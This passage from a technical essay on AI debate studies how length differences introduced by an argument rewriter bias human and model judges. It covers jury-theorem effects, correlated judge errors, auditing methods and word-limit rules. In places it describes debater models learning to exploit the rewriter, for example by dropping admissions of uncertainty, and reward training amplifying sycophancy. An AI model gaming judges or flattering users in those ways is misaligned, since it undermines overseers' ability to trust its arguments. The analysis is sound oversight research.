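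The term m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub> is the difference in the arguments' merits as judges see them, measured by how judges would divide if both arguments were the same length. Judges can prefer a wrong answer even when the lengths are equal. L<sub>A</sub> / L<sub>B</sub> is the length ratio. Its logarithm is zero when the lengths are equal and rises by the same amount each time the ratio doubles. The coefficient k measures how strongly the judge responds to length, and would be zero for a judge who ignored it.

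Xu and colleagues' model of padding has the same form. So do some models of sport, where the extra term can represent an advantage unrelated to merit. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the example of playing at home. The formula is only an illustration here, because nobody appears to have fitted it to debates at several length ratios. The real effect of length might level off, or reverse once an argument becomes tedious.

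The best available guess at the size of the effect is the 11.1-point shift that Liu and colleagues estimated for their verbose debaters, though it was not statistically significant and those debaters also had an extra reason. In an evenly divided group, a shift of that size multiplies the odds by 1.57, an increase of about 0.45 in log-odds.

| Judges choosing a side at equal length | When the gap favours its opponent | When the gap favours that side |
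|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 61% |
| 55% | 44% | 66% |
| 80% | 72% | 86% |
| 95% | 92% | 97% |

The same shift lowers a side's share of judges by 11 points in an even debate, but by under 3 points when 95% of judges would otherwise have chosen that side. The effect is therefore largest in close debates, which are probably common on the hard questions that debate is meant for.

The shift also depends on the size of the gap. If the length ratio in those debates was about 1.25, k is about 2. If we count only the speeches that changed, the ratio was about 1.5 and k is about 1.1. The padded peer reviews at NeurIPS were 2.8 times as long and were rated higher in 64% of pairs, which suggests a lower k of about 0.6 for words that add no content. However, no evaluator compared the two versions directly.

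With k between 0.6 and 2, a 10-word gap between two arguments of about 200 words each would move an even debate by about 1 to 2 points. If one argument had 230 words and the other 150, the debate would move by about 6 to 20 points. Length differences would therefore change few verdicts if the rewriter kept the arguments close in length, but could change many if it didn't.

A much larger set of human votes also points to a modest effect. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a similar formula to about 127,000 votes by people comparing two AI answers in French. After controlling for formatting, an increase of one standard deviation in the length difference was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to 52%. They warn that longer answers may also be more complete, so even this small effect may not be a bias.

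Their results also give reason for caution about correcting verdicts for length after the fact. When they adjusted a ranking of 116 models for length, formatting and language, 36 models moved by at least ten places, but the adjusted ranking agreed no better with outside benchmarks of capability than the original did. The adjustment may have removed some real merit along with the bias.

### Why more judges do not help

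Suppose 55% of judges would favour the right answer if the arguments were equally long, and a length gap lowers that to 44%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, enlarging the panel then makes the majority less reliable instead of more.

| Judges on the panel | Majority right, equal lengths | Majority right, gap favouring the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% |
| 11 | 63% | 34% |
| 101 | 84% | 10% |
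| 1,001 | 99.9% | under 0.01% |

A shift of 0.45 reverses the majority in any debate where 50% to 61% of judges would have favoured the right answer. A large panel can show very precisely what most judges think of the rewritten text, but not whether the rewriting changed their verdict.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a related limit. As a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. In Condorcet's theorem, a big enough jury is almost certain to be right because each juror in effect contributes separate evidence. Real jurors hear the same evidence, so if you know that a defendant is guilty and ten jurors have voted to acquit, you should suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

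Their jurors still interpret any given evidence correctly more often than not, but judges with a length bias might not, even if they are good judges in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, people can be right about most questions and still be wrong more often than not about particular kinds of question. A very large panel's accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of debates in which most judges would favour the right answer after reading the rewritten arguments.

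Panels of model judges have the further problem of overlapping errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges were wrong on the same items and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model did better than the whole panel.

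Making raters' errors independent does not remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate this with 1,000 people rating AI outputs in groups of 200 under shared working conditions. A correlation of 0.1 within each group makes their average only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. But if working conditions push the average preference up by 3 percentage points, it stays 3 points too high even when the raters are fully independent.

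### Agreement and accuracy

An organiser might test argument standardisation by checking whether judges agree more afterwards. A length gap can produce the same result.

When judges would divide evenly between two arguments of equal length, two judges picked at random agree half the time, and so do two separate panels of 101. If the rewriter makes one argument longer and 61% of judges choose it as a result, two judges agree only slightly more often, 52% of the time, but two panels agree about 98% of the time because nearly every panel picks the longer argument. The procedure looks far more consistent, but if the longer argument is right in only half of such debates, the panels are also right only half the time.

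Agreement between judges can also fall. If 80% of judges would have favoured one side and the length gap favours the other, the chance that two judges agree drops from 68% to 60%. A change in agreement therefore doesn't show whether rewriting has made the verdicts better or worse.

Model judges can be consistent and biased at once. *Reliability without Validity* reports that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave nearly the same verdicts when researchers repeated a comparison, with reliability above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have chosen each position about half the time. Qwen chose one position 69% of the time and Gemini 62.5%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also warns that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how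 consistently a set of items measures the same thing.

Researchers can also exaggerate their evidence by counting votes instead of debates. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges compared two sources of answers on repeated samples of 100 items. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when every vote was treated as separate evidence, but in only 52% when each item was counted once. Similarly, if 500 people judge 20 rewritten debates, the experiment has 500 verdicts but only 20 length gaps. A convincing test needs many debates with known answers, and should measure whether rewriting makes judges right more often.

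### Which argument gets longer

The harm depends greatly on whether a rewriter lengthens arguments at random, according to how they are written, or according to which answer they defend.

When a rewrite gives a random side a length advantage, the average judge's accuracy barely changes, but a majority vote can become much less accurate. Suppose every debate is close, with 55% of judges favouring the right answer at equal lengths, and the rewriter gives a random side an advantage of 0.45 in log-odds. A judge's accuracy is 66% when the advantage goes to the right answer and 44% when it goes to the wrong one, which averages almost 55%. But a majority of 101 judges is right about 55% of the time, down from 84% at equal lengths. All the judges read the same rewrite, which shifts them in the same direction, so the panel loses nearly all its advantage over a single judge.

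Giving each judge a separately generated rewrite would solve most of this problem, because the gaps would differ between judges and largely cancel out. The majority would then be right about 83% of the time. Running the rewriter at temperature 0, as Priest did, prevents this cancellation by giving every judge the same gap. Small gaps do little harm even when all the judges read the same rewrite. With gaps of about 10 words in 200 and a k of 2, the panel would still be right about 81% of the time.

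In training, random changes to verdicts mostly average out over many debates, and developers can correct for them if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, a preference-training method that subtracts the expected effect of randomly reversed labels. The method assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but a length gap reverses more verdicts in close debates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise argues that errors in preference data depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

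A rewriter may instead respond to how an argument is written, for example by spelling out terse arguments, explaining technical ones or deleting the qualifications from hedged ones. The effect on accuracy depends on which side tends to write that way. If the rewriter always lengthens the terser argument and the right side is terser in 70% of close debates, the average judge's accuracy rises from 55% to 59%. If the right side is terser in only 30%, accuracy falls to about 50%. A test on today's debaters could therefore show that rewriting helps, but the gain would disappear once debaters on the wrong side became terse too.

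Debaters can't control the final length directly, but training gives them a reason to learn what the rewriter expands. A debater might submit a compressed outline and let the rewriter fill in the reasoning. If both sides did this, the length gap would shrink, but judges would be reading reasons the rewriter supplied. Debaters would also learn to stop admitting uncertainty if the rewriter cut qualifications and judges favoured the longer argument.

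Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how training can magnify such a preference. If a bias raises the share of people preferring one response from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the data exactly will add 0.12 to the difference between the two responses' scores. Training on those scores then multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by e<sup>0.12/λ</sup>, where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise 3.3-fold. These values are illustrative. A shift of 0.45, nearly four times as large, would enter the reward in the same way.

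*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same mechanism in models that learn to agree with users. In the paper's computational experiments, the reward often favoured agreement, and training on that reward changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

A rewriter is most dangerous when it favours one answer, because it could write more for that side and compress the other. If the favoured answer were usually right, verdicts would become more accurate on average, but judges would partly be repeating the rewriter's preference. When that answer was wrong, the rewriter would push every judge towards the same mistake. Training would then reward a system for defending whichever answer the rewriter favours, which defeats the purpose of having an opponent expose errors that other AI systems share.

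Nobody seems to have measured this in debate, but summaries of political texts give some reason for concern. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles. Centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, compared with about 33% in a balanced summary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models summarising European Parliament debates left out some speakers depending on when they spoke, their language and their party. A rewriter that must keep every point should omit content less unevenly, because a summary has to leave out much more than a rewrite does.

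### Auditing the rewriter

Organisers can look for these patterns before they recruit any judges. The table shows what each check should find.

| Check | Random changes | Changes that depend on writing style | Changes that favour an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare length ratios before and after rewriting | The ratio moves in both directions, with no average lean | The ratio moves towards terse, technical or unhedged arguments, for example | The ratio moves towards the same answer |
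| Swap the sides | The extra words follow neither style nor answer | The extra words follow the style | The extra words follow the answer |
| Rewrite the rewrite | The new change is unrelated to the first | The new change is small, because the styles now match | The same side gains again |

If length ratios vary as little as Cekini and colleagues found in rewritten news articles, comparing them across roughly 80 debates would give an 80% chance of detecting a rewriter that lengthened one side by an average of 2% relative to the other. "Yes" and "no" should be the right answer equally often in these debates. Otherwise, a rewriter that favoured "yes" could look as if it favoured the truth.

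Swapping sides means exchanging the conclusions while keeping the writing styles. In the invented debate about tomato plants, an auditor could write a terse and a repetitive argument for both frost and overwatering, then test each side's terse argument against the other side's repetitive one. If the terse argument grows in both tests, the rewriter is responding to style, but if the frost argument grows in both, it is favouring frost. When the rewriter receives both arguments together, the auditor should also reverse their order, since the parliamentary summaries tended to omit speakers from the middle of a debate.

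A second rewrite is harder to interpret, because repeated rewriting moves texts towards a typical length. An argument that is still short after the first rewrite may grow in the second for that reason alone.

A second rewrite can also help researchers measure how judges respond to length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method for reward models in *RATE*. To test whether a reward model gives higher scores for an attribute such as length, they ask a language model to change only that attribute in a text. Because the language model usually changes other things too, they then have it rewrite the new version to restore the original attribute, and compare the scores of the two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original text. Side effects common to both rewrites then cancel out.

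The researchers tested this with film reviews, adding spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also corrected the spelling and raised the score to −5.6, which made it look as if the opening vowel had lowered the score. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6, which shows that the opening letter made no difference. Across the reviews, the estimated effect of the opening vowel stayed near zero when the researchers compared the two rewrites, however many mistakes they had added. When they compared the original with a single rewrite, the estimated effect grew as they added mistakes.

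When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, they estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short texts gives. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between those texts.

The method assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions and that their influence on the score doesn't depend on the attribute under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model that shortens an argument may drop a reason that it can't reliably restore when it lengthens the result. If the original argument is long, comparing the two rewrites would mainly show the effect of adding words to a shortened case. If it is short, the comparison would mainly show the effect of expanding a case and then cutting it. Researchers should therefore report the two results separately.

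Reber and colleagues tested only automated scorers. To adapt their method to debate, researchers could show one group of judges the shortened rewrite and another group the lengthened one, both against the same opposing argument. They could then use the difference in verdicts to estimate k for the kind of text judges would read, provided they also checked which reasons the rewriting had removed.

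## Setting word limits and length targets for the rewriter

An organiser can try to prevent a length gap by telling the rewriter how long each argument should be. But models don't always write to the requested length, and two arguments can be equally long in more than one way.

### Ways to control length

The loosest control is one cap for all arguments, such as "no more than 200 words". A cap shortens long arguments but doesn't lengthen short ones, so a 200-word argument can still be paired with a 120-word one, a length ratio of 1.67.

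A common target is tighter. The organiser asks for 200 words and accepts anything within a tolerance band around that number. If the band extends a fraction t on either side of the target, the largest length ratio it allows is

(1 + t) / (1 − t).

If each rewrite must be within 10% of the target length, the longer one can be up to 1.22 times as long as the shorter. A 5% limit lowers that maximum ratio to 1.11, and a 2% limit lowers it to 1.04. If k, the strength of a judge's response to length, is between 0.6 and 2, a ratio of 1.22 would move an evenly divided debate by about 3 to 10 points, and a ratio of 1.04 would move it by at most 2 points.

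Alternatively, the organiser can set each argument's target to its original length, which preserves the length ratio between the debaters' arguments. A good model with a strict prompt stays fairly close to the original length even without a word count, as GPT-5.6 Terra did when it rewrote news articles.

The organiser also has to decide what happens when a rewrite misses its target. Cutting a rewrite off at the limit always fixes excess length, but it removes the end of the argument, where the debater may have put the conclusion or the best reason. It also can't help a text that is too short. Asking for a longer version without giving a number is risky too. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, the model-written passages went from shorter than the human ones to longer than them when they were lengthened.

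The other option is to generate the text again until it fits. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, did this for reading passages with a target of 300 or 600 words. Ordinary code counted the words and accepted a passage if its length was between 90% and 120% of the target. Otherwise the system tried again, and if no attempt fitted, it kept the closest one. That range is too wide for a debate, because both arguments could pass even if one were a third longer than the other.

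In pilot runs, the passages tended to be too short, especially when the prompt asked for simple language. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by requesting 40% more words than they wanted at the easiest of five reading levels, 30% more at the next, and no extra at the two hardest. To get 300 words of very simple text, they requested 420. A debate organiser who wants a plain style might need a similar correction, measured on the rewriter they plan to use.

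Regeneration is useless if the rewriter runs at temperature 0 with the same prompt, since it will produce nearly the same text every time. The organiser would have to change the requested word count or tell the model how many words to remove.

Each new attempt also risks losing content. When Zhou and colleagues edited passages to change their reading level, they scored each edit by how many of the source's names, numbers and keywords it kept. Names counted for 45% of the score, numbers for 35% and keywords for 20%, and an edit generally needed at least 0.72 to pass. The average score was 0.92 to 0.93, but an edit could lose four-fifths of the numbers and still pass if it kept everything else. The check would also miss a rewrite that turned an increase of 20% into a decrease of 20%, as Zhou and colleagues point out. In a debate, it could miss the loss of a "because" that connected two facts.

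### Word limits in debate experiments

Debate experiments have mostly capped the length of the debaters' arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* ran three rounds and allowed each debater 150 words per argument, or 900 words across both debaters. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant could write 300 words per argument, so judges saw about as much text under either procedure. A word filter enforced the limits. The debaters aimed for 100 words, so one who used all 150 would still have written 1.5 times as much as an opponent who stayed on target.

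Carro and colleagues relied on the prompt to keep their debaters within 100 words a turn, which controls the length gap only to the extent that the model follows the prompt.

### How closely models follow a requested length

Models from early 2025 were poor at following length instructions. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on writing tasks in English and Chinese, with ten required lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). Each instruction set the length as an exact target, a maximum or a minimum.

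Each answer received a score out of 100. When the target was an exact length, a text 10% too long scored 82 and a text 10% too short scored 61, because the researchers considered excess words easier to fix. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Average miss, exact length | Score, exact length | Score, "at most" | Score, "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
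| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

The models obeyed caps well because any shorter text satisfies a cap, but a debate organiser needs the two lengths to match. The averages understate how well the models would do in a debate, since they include texts of thousands of words. At 128 words or fewer, o3-mini always scored above 80, and a score of 80 corresponds to a text about 11% too long or 4% too short.

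Part of the problem was that the models estimated their own output length poorly. When Zhang and colleagues had them add a word count to their answers, the counts were often wrong, and one model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, repeated the number in the instruction regardless of how much it had written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found a similar weakness in three small open models, whose estimates got worse as the text got longer. The Qwen models that estimated length better also tended to control it better. A reasoning model can partly compensate by drafting an answer, counting the words and revising, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with some success on short texts, but it is safer to count the words with a program.

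Later models have done better, though on different tasks. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash missed targets of 300 and 600 words by 7% to 12% on average, after about two attempts per passage and with the correction for short texts.

If two 200-word rewrites each missed their target by 8% on average, independently and in either direction, they would typically end up about 23 words apart. With no length instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra's consistency implies a gap of only about 10 words between rewrites of two equally long arguments. The comparison is rough, because a model writing from scratch has no source text to guide its length. But it suggests that setting the same target for both rewrites could make equally long arguments less equal, unless the organiser also checks that the results fall within a narrow range.

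The newest models vary widely in how well they keep to a word limit. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models to read a set of documents about an invented military crisis and write a brief stating the planning problem. The prompt capped the brief at 3,000 words, and the researchers cut anything beyond that before grading. They cut none of GPT-6 Astra's 50 briefs but shortened 29 of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 30. These briefs were far longer than a typical debate argument, and a cap is easier to meet than an exact target, so the results don't show how close GPT-6 Astra would come to a 200-word target.

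They do show that a cap can reduce how much a text covers. The graders checked each brief against a list of points that experts thought it should contain. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the cap, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. None of its capped briefs had been truncated, so the model had presumably left out relevant points to stay within the limit. A rewriter that follows its word limit perfectly could drop a debater's reason in the same way, leaving no sign of the cut.

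The cap also had the advantage of reducing the correlation between the length of a model's briefs and its score from 0.70 to 0.26. The ranking of the models barely changed.

### Three meanings of equal length

An invented debate shows how much depends on what the organiser means by "equal". Two systems disagree about whether a landscape dates from 1780 or 1850. The case for 1780 takes 90 words and gives one reason, which is that somebody painted "1780" in the corner. The case for 1850 takes 300 words and gives four reasons:

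- The sky contains cobalt blue, a pigment that went on sale only in the 1800s.
- The canvas has the stamp of a shop that opened in 1846.
- The view includes a church tower that the parish built in 1831.
- The date in the corner runs across a crack in the old paint, so somebody added it later.

The organiser wants the judge to read 300 words in total, and could divide them in three ways.

| Rule | Case for 1780 | Case for 1850 | Length ratio (1850 to 1780) | Words per reason (1780, 1850) |
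|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 90 words | 300 words | 3.3 | 90, 75 |
| Equal words | 150 | 150 | 1.0 | 150, 38 |
| Equal percentage change | 69 | 231 | 3.3 | 69, 58 |
| Equal space per reason | 60 | 240 | 4.0 | 60, 60 |

If both cases must have the same number of words, the rewriter has to add 60 words to a case with no further evidence. It could pad, perhaps by saying that a date on a painting is important evidence of when the artist made it. Worse, it could invent a detail, such as a resemblance between the numerals and the artist's handwriting. The case for 1850 loses half its words. The rewriter might keep all four facts and cut the explanations, leaving "the sky contains cobalt blue" without the pigment's history. A judge who doesn't know that history can't use the fact. Or the rewriter might drop a whole reason. Losing the crack in the paint would be especially bad because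 it counters the other side's only evidence.

With an equal percentage change, the rewriter cuts both cases by 23%. Neither needs padding, and each side keeps the share of the judge's attention it had before. This is fair only if the original lengths were fair. If the case for 1850 had been one reason repeated four times, it would keep its length advantage under this rule. Debaters would also learn to write long originals to get more space in the final version.

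Allowing 60 words per reason gives both sides the same information density, but it widens the gap in length because the case for 1780 originally had more words for its reason. Reasons also need different amounts of space. The date in the corner takes about ten words to state, while the pigment takes some explaining. Somebody would also have to count the reasons, which Huber and Niklaus found software does unreliably, and a debater could gain another 60 words by presenting the pigment and its history as separate reasons.

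Equal percentage change does the least damage to this pair of the three rules, but the lengths of the originals also need some control. It may be most sensible to give both debaters the same word limit before they write, as the debate experiments did, and then have the rewriter keep each argument at its original length. The debaters, who are more likely than the rewriter to know which reason matters most, would then decide what to leave out. A side with only one reason could still write less than its opponent, but the rewriter would not widen the gap.

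### Shorter text and reading time

All of these rules count words, but a word in one text may take longer to read than a word in another. Cekini and colleagues compared 496 news articles with GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites and found that the predicted reading time per word was 1.6% higher for the rewrites (233.4 milliseconds, up from 229.9). The rewrites had fewer words, so the predicted time for a whole article still fell by 1.2%, from 117.1 seconds to 115.6.

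The more the model shortened an article, the more the time per word tended to increase (the correlation between the change in length and the change in time per word was −0.46). The articles it shortened most also tended to shift furthest toward longer words and to use fewer common words. An argument that a rewriter has shortened to meet a limit may therefore be harder to read, per word, than an opponent's argument that it left alone.

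The reading times are predictions from a model that Cekini and colleagues trained on recordings of people's eye movements; nobody timed people reading these articles. On texts the model had not seen before, its predictions were off by an average of 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, several times the 3.5-millisecond difference between the articles and their rewrites. These errors can largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but only if the model makes the same errors on human and AI writing. It was trained on newspaper articles, a detective novel and encyclopedia entries, so it had little chance to learn how people read a language model's prose.

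Even if the predictions are right, the average reading time per word can rise without any word becoming harder. Short, common words such as "of" and "that" take the least time to read, so removing them raises the average for the words that remain. The changes in length were also small, and halving an argument could have quite different effects. For now, the study is a reason to avoid very heavy cuts, but it is too indirect to justify replacing word counts with predicted reading times.

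### A uniform limit on appeal briefs

Courts have argued over whether the same word limit is equally fair to both sides. In 2014, a committee on the rules for US federal appeals proposed cutting the limit for main briefs from 14,000 words to 12,500. It believed the courts had miscalculated in 1998, when they replaced a 50-page limit with a word count. The old limit worked out to 280 words a page, and the committee thought 250 was more accurate. A judge who had helped write the 1998 rule replied that there had been no miscalculation, and that the number came from counting the words in Supreme Court briefs and from an earlier rule in his own court.

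Sisk and Heise warned that the cut could hurt appellants more than appellees. An appellant has to overcome the court's tendency to uphold rulings. That means explaining the facts and the law in enough detail to show a mistake, and guessing which argument will appeal to the judges, while an appellee can often rely on the ruling itself. The American Academy of Appellate Lawyers also opposed the change, arguing that it would do the most harm in complex cases.

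The reasoning is plausible, but the data behind it are weak. The link between long briefs and successful appeals probably reflects the complexity of the cases. Appellees' briefs were also longer on average (10,007 words, compared with 9,320 for appellants), so a lower cap might force at least as many appellees to cut. The argument that a cap would burden appellants more depends on their needing the words more, and nobody has measured that.

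The courts settled on a limit of 13,000 words from 1 December 2016. According to the Seventh Circuit's *Changes to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2016), lawyers who rely on the word limit must certify their word count and may use their word processor's figure. Headings, footnotes and quotations count towards the limit, while tables of contents and citations do not. Individual courts may accept longer briefs. The National Law Review reported at the time that several courts had decided not to follow all of the new rules, among them the Ninth Circuit, where Sisk and Heise had collected their data.

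The rules give the two sides different word limits. In an ordinary appeal, the appellant can also file a 6,500-word reply, for a total of 19,500 words against the appellee's 13,000. When both sides challenge the ruling, the appellee's main brief can run to 15,300 words, because it has to attack the ruling and answer the appellant in one document. A debate organiser could likewise allow more words to a side that has several claims to answer. Debaters would then have a reason not to add weak claims, since each one would give their opponent more words to reply.

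## Whether equal length removes the advantage

When two arguments have the same word count, neither can win merely by being longer. But a longer argument can also win because it gives more reasons or makes its author look thorough or expert, and matching length does much less to reduce these effects. The most closely related experiments suggest that matching shrinks the advantage of longer text without removing it.

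### Bulk, reasons and impressions

If a judge rewards the amount of text regardless of its content, matching length removes almost all of the advantage. But length alone may not impress many readers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, repeated GPT-4's answers three times and had GPT-4 compare them with single copies. The tripled answers lost more often than they won. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious filler. Nobody seems to have tried the same test on people.

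Two arguments with the same word count can still contain different numbers of reasons. In the invented dispute over when an artist painted a landscape, the rewriter could give each side 150 words, and the case for 1850 could still have four reasons while the other side had one. The advantage of having more reasons is mostly legitimate, and matching lengths can reduce it only by making the rewriter drop some of them.

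Matching length only partly equalises the impression two arguments make. A longer text has more room for definitions, signposts and qualifications, which make its author look careful. At equal length, one side can still look more expert because it uses technical terms, as in Liu and colleagues' jargon debates, or has better formatting. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, even after they controlled for length. Tone may matter too. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis of votes on a website where people compare AI answers, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A rewriter that gives both arguments the same formatting and tone should remove most of these differences, so argument standardisation and length matching are more useful together than apart.

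Readers might also treat length as a sign that the author took time over the text. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence against this. Among pairs of chatbot answers, an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often, but one that was slow to appear for its length gained no detectable advantage. When the delay came from congestion at the provider, doubling the wait changed the chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) did find that slower answers won more votes, but it warns that another difference between the answers could explain this.

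The 13.9-point advantage corresponds to a k of about 0.57, where k measures how strongly a judge responds to length. That is close to the 0.6 from the padded peer reviews. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the longer chatbot answers could also have been better.

### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues ran the closest direct test of length matching. They started from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model answers 805 requests and GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 also wrote. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

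Hu and colleagues propose that the judge's view of an answer's quality combines two things:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers traits that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which tends to grow with length. The researchers estimate it using entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable a text is. When they prompted GPT-4 for illogical, biased or toxic answers with about the same information mass as before, win rates fell well below 50%. When they asked for more detail, information mass and win rates both rose.

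They also had GPT-4 write answers of five different lengths and compared each set with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length in words | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Extra length stopped helping somewhere above 700 words. The longest answers had about six times as many words as the shortest, but their entropy score was only 26% higher, so each additional word seems to have added less. But entropy is a poor measure of the number of good reasons, because an invented fact or an irrelevant digression can raise it as much as a sound argument.

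To match lengths, Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark with five reference answers to each request, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. It compares each answer with the reference in the same range. They asked 25 people who work with language models in the technology industry to judge answers against both the ordinary and the matched references. Three models wrote the answers under three prompts, which asked for a concise answer, a detailed one, or one that was detailed, relevant and logical.

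| Model and prompt | People, ordinary reference | People, matched reference | GPT-4 as judge, statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4, detailed and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed and logical | 53.5% | 51.6% | 42.6% |
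| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 8.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed and logical | 46.6% | 43.2% | 40.6% |

The last column shows the result of correcting for length with a formula instead of matching it.

For GPT-4, matching lengths roughly halved the gap between detailed and concise answers, from 51 points to 26, but for the other two models it closed only about a seventh of the gap. GPT-4's concise answers won 30% of their comparisons with GPT-4 references of the same length, whereas they should have won about half if length were the whole explanation.

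However, the matching was loose enough to put a 60-word answer and a 190-word answer in the same range, so the concise answers may still have been much shorter than their references. The prompt for concise answers also asked for only the most crucial points, which may have removed content that an ordinary answer of equal length would keep. Changing the reference also changed its content as well as its length. The results suggest that length matching helps, but they can't show how much of the advantage would remain if the arguments were within a few percent of each other in length.

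### Reversing which text is longer

In a more recent experiment, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated legal work, such as client emails and counter-arguments, that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two outputs directly, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But the better outputs were also longer, so the lawyers could have been responding to length.

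Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the lower-quality outputs, reversing which output in each pair was longer, and lawyers from the original group judged 300 of the new pairs. About 66% of the above-chance preference for the better output was associated with its length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it.

If the same proportion applies to the overall figure of 66.9%, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 points above chance. The better output would then win about 56% of the time at equal length and only 45% when it was shorter. This rough calculation suggests that even experienced lawyers would distinguish the two levels of quality only weakly if the outputs were equally long.

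Yang and colleagues point out that preferring longer outputs need not be a bias, because good legal work often takes more words to cover exceptions and details. The regenerated outputs may also have gained useful content as they got longer. The result is a reason not to assume that experts can ignore length, but it doesn't show that they made mistakes.

No study of persuasion or AI debate appears to have compared which side people choose when the same two opposing arguments are equal in length and when they are not.

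### Correcting for length afterwards

Instead of changing the texts, researchers can let judges read them as they are and estimate what the result would have been at equal length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, do this with a regression:

log-odds of preferring the tested model = M + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + D.

M is the difference between the tested model and the reference model, and D adjusts for how hard each request is. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices about that model. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one.

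They fit the formula to the judge's existing verdicts, then set the length term to zero and recalculate the probability for every request. The average is meant to be the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

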